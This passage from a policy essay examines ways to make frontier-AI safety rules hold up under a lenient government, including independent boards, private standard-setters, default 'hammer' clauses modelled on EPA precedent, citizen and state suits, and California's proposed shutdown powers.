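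In every design except the FINRA-style body, the president could dismiss the person who decides or that person's boss. Sunstein suggests that a president might publicly promise to dismiss commissioners only for cause. He concedes that nobody could enforce the promise but thinks it could still matter. Custom did protect the Securities and Exchange Commission for decades. But a promise binds only the president who makes it, and Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

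Thomas would give members of the FINRA-style board staggered terms of more than four years and let only the board remove them. This would protect the members better than it would protect their rules. Courts do not let private bodies make law alone, so the government supervisor would have to approve every rule, and the president could dismiss the supervisor. A president who wanted weak rules could therefore block new ones. Changing existing rules would be harder, because Thomas would require the supervisor to take public comment, give reasons and face review in court.

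The FRONTIER Act would bind a lenient government less than it first appears to. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary does not have to act. The Secretary must report emergency orders to Congress within three days, but the section on orders requires no report when the Secretary decides against an order. No other federal official, not even the president, could use another route to restrict a model because of such a risk. First orders lapse after 45 days and final ones after 90, unless the Secretary makes a new finding.

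The bill also lets the under secretary raise, but not lower, the thresholds that decide which companies it covers. A lenient administration could therefore exempt companies by regulation, and a stricter successor would need Congress to cover them again.

### A standard-setter outside the government

Gadinis, who teaches law at Berkeley, concludes that any federal AI regulator would answer to the White House, since the president can now dismiss the heads of most agencies. *Slaughter* may not apply to bodies that only investigate or that serve Congress, but those could not order a company to stop, so Gadinis is right about the regulators most important for preventing AI catastrophes.

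His alternative, modelled on accounting, is a private body that writes a standard for AI safety, with independent auditors to check that companies follow it. Professional bodies set up an international committee in London in 1973 to write accounting standards. The American Securities and Exchange Commission would not recognise the committee's rules until the committee changed, and in 2001 a board replaced it. The board's members worked full-time, cut their ties to firms and drew salaries from a separate foundation. Since 2009 a group of securities regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board, but has no other power over it. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards. The United States has its own Financial Accounting Standards Board, with a similar design.

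Gadinis thinks AI companies have already built much of what a standard would contain. Microsoft, for example, has reviewed more than 1,900 sensitive uses of AI since 2019, and once refused to put real-time facial recognition on police body cameras. He also points out that companies cannot supply a check on themselves. OpenAI designed its nonprofit board to check its chief executive, but the board failed when it tried to do so.

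American accounting standards bind companies because the Securities and Exchange Commission recognises them, and the president can now dismiss its commissioners. Investors and companies protect the standards because they rely on them every day and would object if the government dropped them. Only a handful of companies would use an AI safety standard, and some of them might be glad if the government dropped it.

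Politicians have also made the American accounting board back down without dismissing anyone. In the early 1990s it proposed that companies count employee stock options as an expense, which would have cut reported profits. The Senate passed a resolution against the proposal by 88 votes to 9 in 1994, and the board dropped the requirement for ten years. In 2009, during the financial crisis, members of Congress told the board's chairman to loosen the rules on valuing assets or they would legislate. The board changed the rules about three weeks later. It backed down both times when a rule was about to cost somebody a lot of money, which is when an AI safety rule would matter most.

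Audits also need to carry a penalty for failure. If an auditor refuses to sign a listed company's accounts, the stock exchange may delist the company. An AI company that failed a safety audit would lose little unless customers or insurers dropped it or the law barred it from operating. If the law did so, a government official would again be in charge of enforcement.

### What happens when an agency does nothing

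Congress can also limit a government's freedom by writing a default rule into law that takes effect automatically if an agency misses a deadline. Kornbluh wants such a rule for AI and cites the hazardous-waste law as a precedent.

By 1984 Congress no longer trusted the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate toxic waste. The EPA had been slow to carry out a 1976 law, and its administrator had resigned in 1983 after a fight with Congress over toxic-waste records. In 1984 Congress amended the law, setting a series of deadlines for the EPA to say how companies must treat each kind of hazardous waste before burying it. A clause that lawyers called the hammer banned companies from burying any listed waste that still lacked a treatment standard after the last deadline, 8 May 1990.

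The hammer, a complete ban that would take effect if the agency missed its deadline, changed what the industry wanted. Suppose that a treatment standard would cost companies $40 million a year and the ban $100 million. Without the hammer, each year of delay saves them $40 million. With it, each year of delay after the deadline costs them an extra $60 million, so they have a reason to press the agency to finish the standard.

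The EPA issued its rules for solvents and dioxins in November 1986, one day early, and signed the last batch on the final day. At two deadlines in between, it left some wastes without a standard, and a milder default allowed companies to bury them only under extra conditions. This was much better than its usual record. The Environmental and Energy Study Institute and the Environmental Law Institute reported in 1985 that the agency had met only about 14% of the deadlines in environmental laws. The hammer may not be the only reason for the improvement, since Congress was also watching hazardous waste unusually closely. Haste also led to mistakes. In 1992 a federal court struck down parts of the last batch that let companies dilute some wastes when they should have treated them.

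A similar clause in the 1990 Clean Air Act worked less well. If the EPA was eighteen months late with a standard for an industry's toxic emissions, factories had to apply for individual limits. When the applications came due in 2002, with dozens of standards overdue, the agency split the application into two parts and gave factories two more years for the second. An environmental group sued, and the agency agreed to a shorter delay.

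Some AI proposals have the opposite default. The American AI Security Act, which two House members introduced in November, would have the National Security Agency review powerful models before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that a company could release its model if the government missed a 30-day deadline, or 60 days with an extension. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds the same weakness in a framework that relies on CAISSI, because the requirement would be binding only to the extent that the centre had the staff to meet it.

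Suppose the government can review 10 models a year and companies submit 25. If companies can release a model when the government misses its review deadline, 15 models go out untested. A government that wanted to relax the rules could halve the reviewers' budget, and 20 models would go out untested without any change in the law. If a missed deadline blocks release instead, the same cut would leave 20 models waiting, and AI companies would lobby for more reviewers. The Sanders–Casar bill has the second kind of default, because its pause lasts until the new department writes its rules.

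Even with a strict default, the new department could end the pause within a month by issuing lenient rules. Some laws deal with this by forbidding an agency to weaken a standard once it has set one. In January 2001 the Clinton administration required new central air conditioners to be 30% more efficient, and the Bush administration later cut the increase to 20%. A federal appeals court restored the original standard in 2004, because the statute did not allow the energy department to lower it. The law stopped a government from relaxing a rule, but the case took years, and an AI model can be obsolete within months.

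A president can also decline to enforce a default. In 2024 Congress banned the video app TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it by 19 January 2025. The Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously, and the ban took effect on time. The next day President Trump took office and told the attorney general, the only person the law allowed to enforce it, not to do so. He repeated the instruction until the owner gave up majority control of the American business a year later.

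### Letting other people sue

Since 1970 many American environmental laws have let private citizens sue polluters, and sue the EPA if it fails to do something the law requires. These suits often get an agency to act. Congress's auditors found that nine of the 32 major rules the EPA issued between 2008 and 2013 followed settlements of suits over missed deadlines. The settlements set dates for the rules but did not determine their content.

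People who want to sue must show that they have suffered harm or soon will. In 2006 a federal appeals court let an environmental group challenge an EPA rule that raised each person's lifetime risk of skin cancer by about 1 in 200,000, because two to four of the group's nearly half a million members could be expected to develop it. A model with a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing everyone would put each person at greater risk than that, but both sides in the EPA case roughly accepted the risk estimate, and nobody has such an estimate for AI. The Supreme Court has also rejected claims based on harms it considered speculative.

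State attorneys general could be better placed to sue. The FRONTIER Act lets them seek fines of up to $1 million per violation per day from developers that break its reporting and verification rules. But a state cannot start a case while the US attorney general is suing the same company over the same violations, and it must stop any such case already under way. A US attorney general who wanted to protect a company could sue it and then settle cheaply.

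Citizens could probably get a court to make the under secretary issue overdue rules, because the FRONTIER Act says that the under secretary "shall" issue them within 180 days. But the Act says that the Commerce Secretary "may" issue emergency orders, and courts very rarely review an official's decision not to use a power. Congress could write a firmer duty, such as requiring the Secretary to decide whether to issue an order, and publish the reasons, within ten days of a verifier's warning. A lenient Secretary could still decide against an order, but would have to defend the decision publicly and perhaps in court.

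Under Anthropic's draft, federal judges would make the final decision to halt a model, but only after the Commerce Department asks them to. Judges serve for life, so they are well protected from political pressure. The arrangement protects companies against a hasty government but does nothing when the government prefers not to act.

Kornbluh notes that the Supreme Court has told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of the law. This will make it harder for an administration to relax an AI law by reinterpreting it. It will also make it harder to stretch an old law to cover a new danger, which is a reason for Congress to write precise duties and update them often.

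### State regulators

A state can act even when no federal official wants to. The expert panel that advised California's governor on auditors also wants state officials to be able to order an emergency shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous AI system. It would cut the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and require large developers to show they can shut down their models. Jefferson Public Radio reports that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly on the reporting and shutdown proposals. Legislators can introduce bills starting 7 December.

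No president can dismiss a Californian regulator, and many of the largest AI companies are based in the state. But California's politicians also face elections. Governor Gavin Newsom, who now promotes the panel's plan, vetoed a bill in 2024 that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. The state also depends on money from the industry. Kornbluh writes that Anthropic's going public made hundreds of employees worth more than $100 million each. If 300 of them each sold $100 million of stock while living in California, the state would collect about $4 billion at its top income tax rate of 13.3%.

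Congress can override state laws. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits and report incidents. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) names the California and New York safety laws among the bill's targets. The bill does not list shutdown orders, so California might keep the power to issue them, but without reports and audits its officials would have little idea when to do so.

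A bill to override state AI laws would usually need 60 votes in the Senate, as would a bill to create a federal regulator. The rule that makes federal AI law so hard to pass therefore also protects existing state laws. Supporters of strict rules could still accept a ban on stricter state laws in return for a federal regulator. If a later president then told the regulator to do nothing, California could no longer step in with stricter rules of its own. Under Trahan's revised outline it could, because federal law would displace only weaker state rules.
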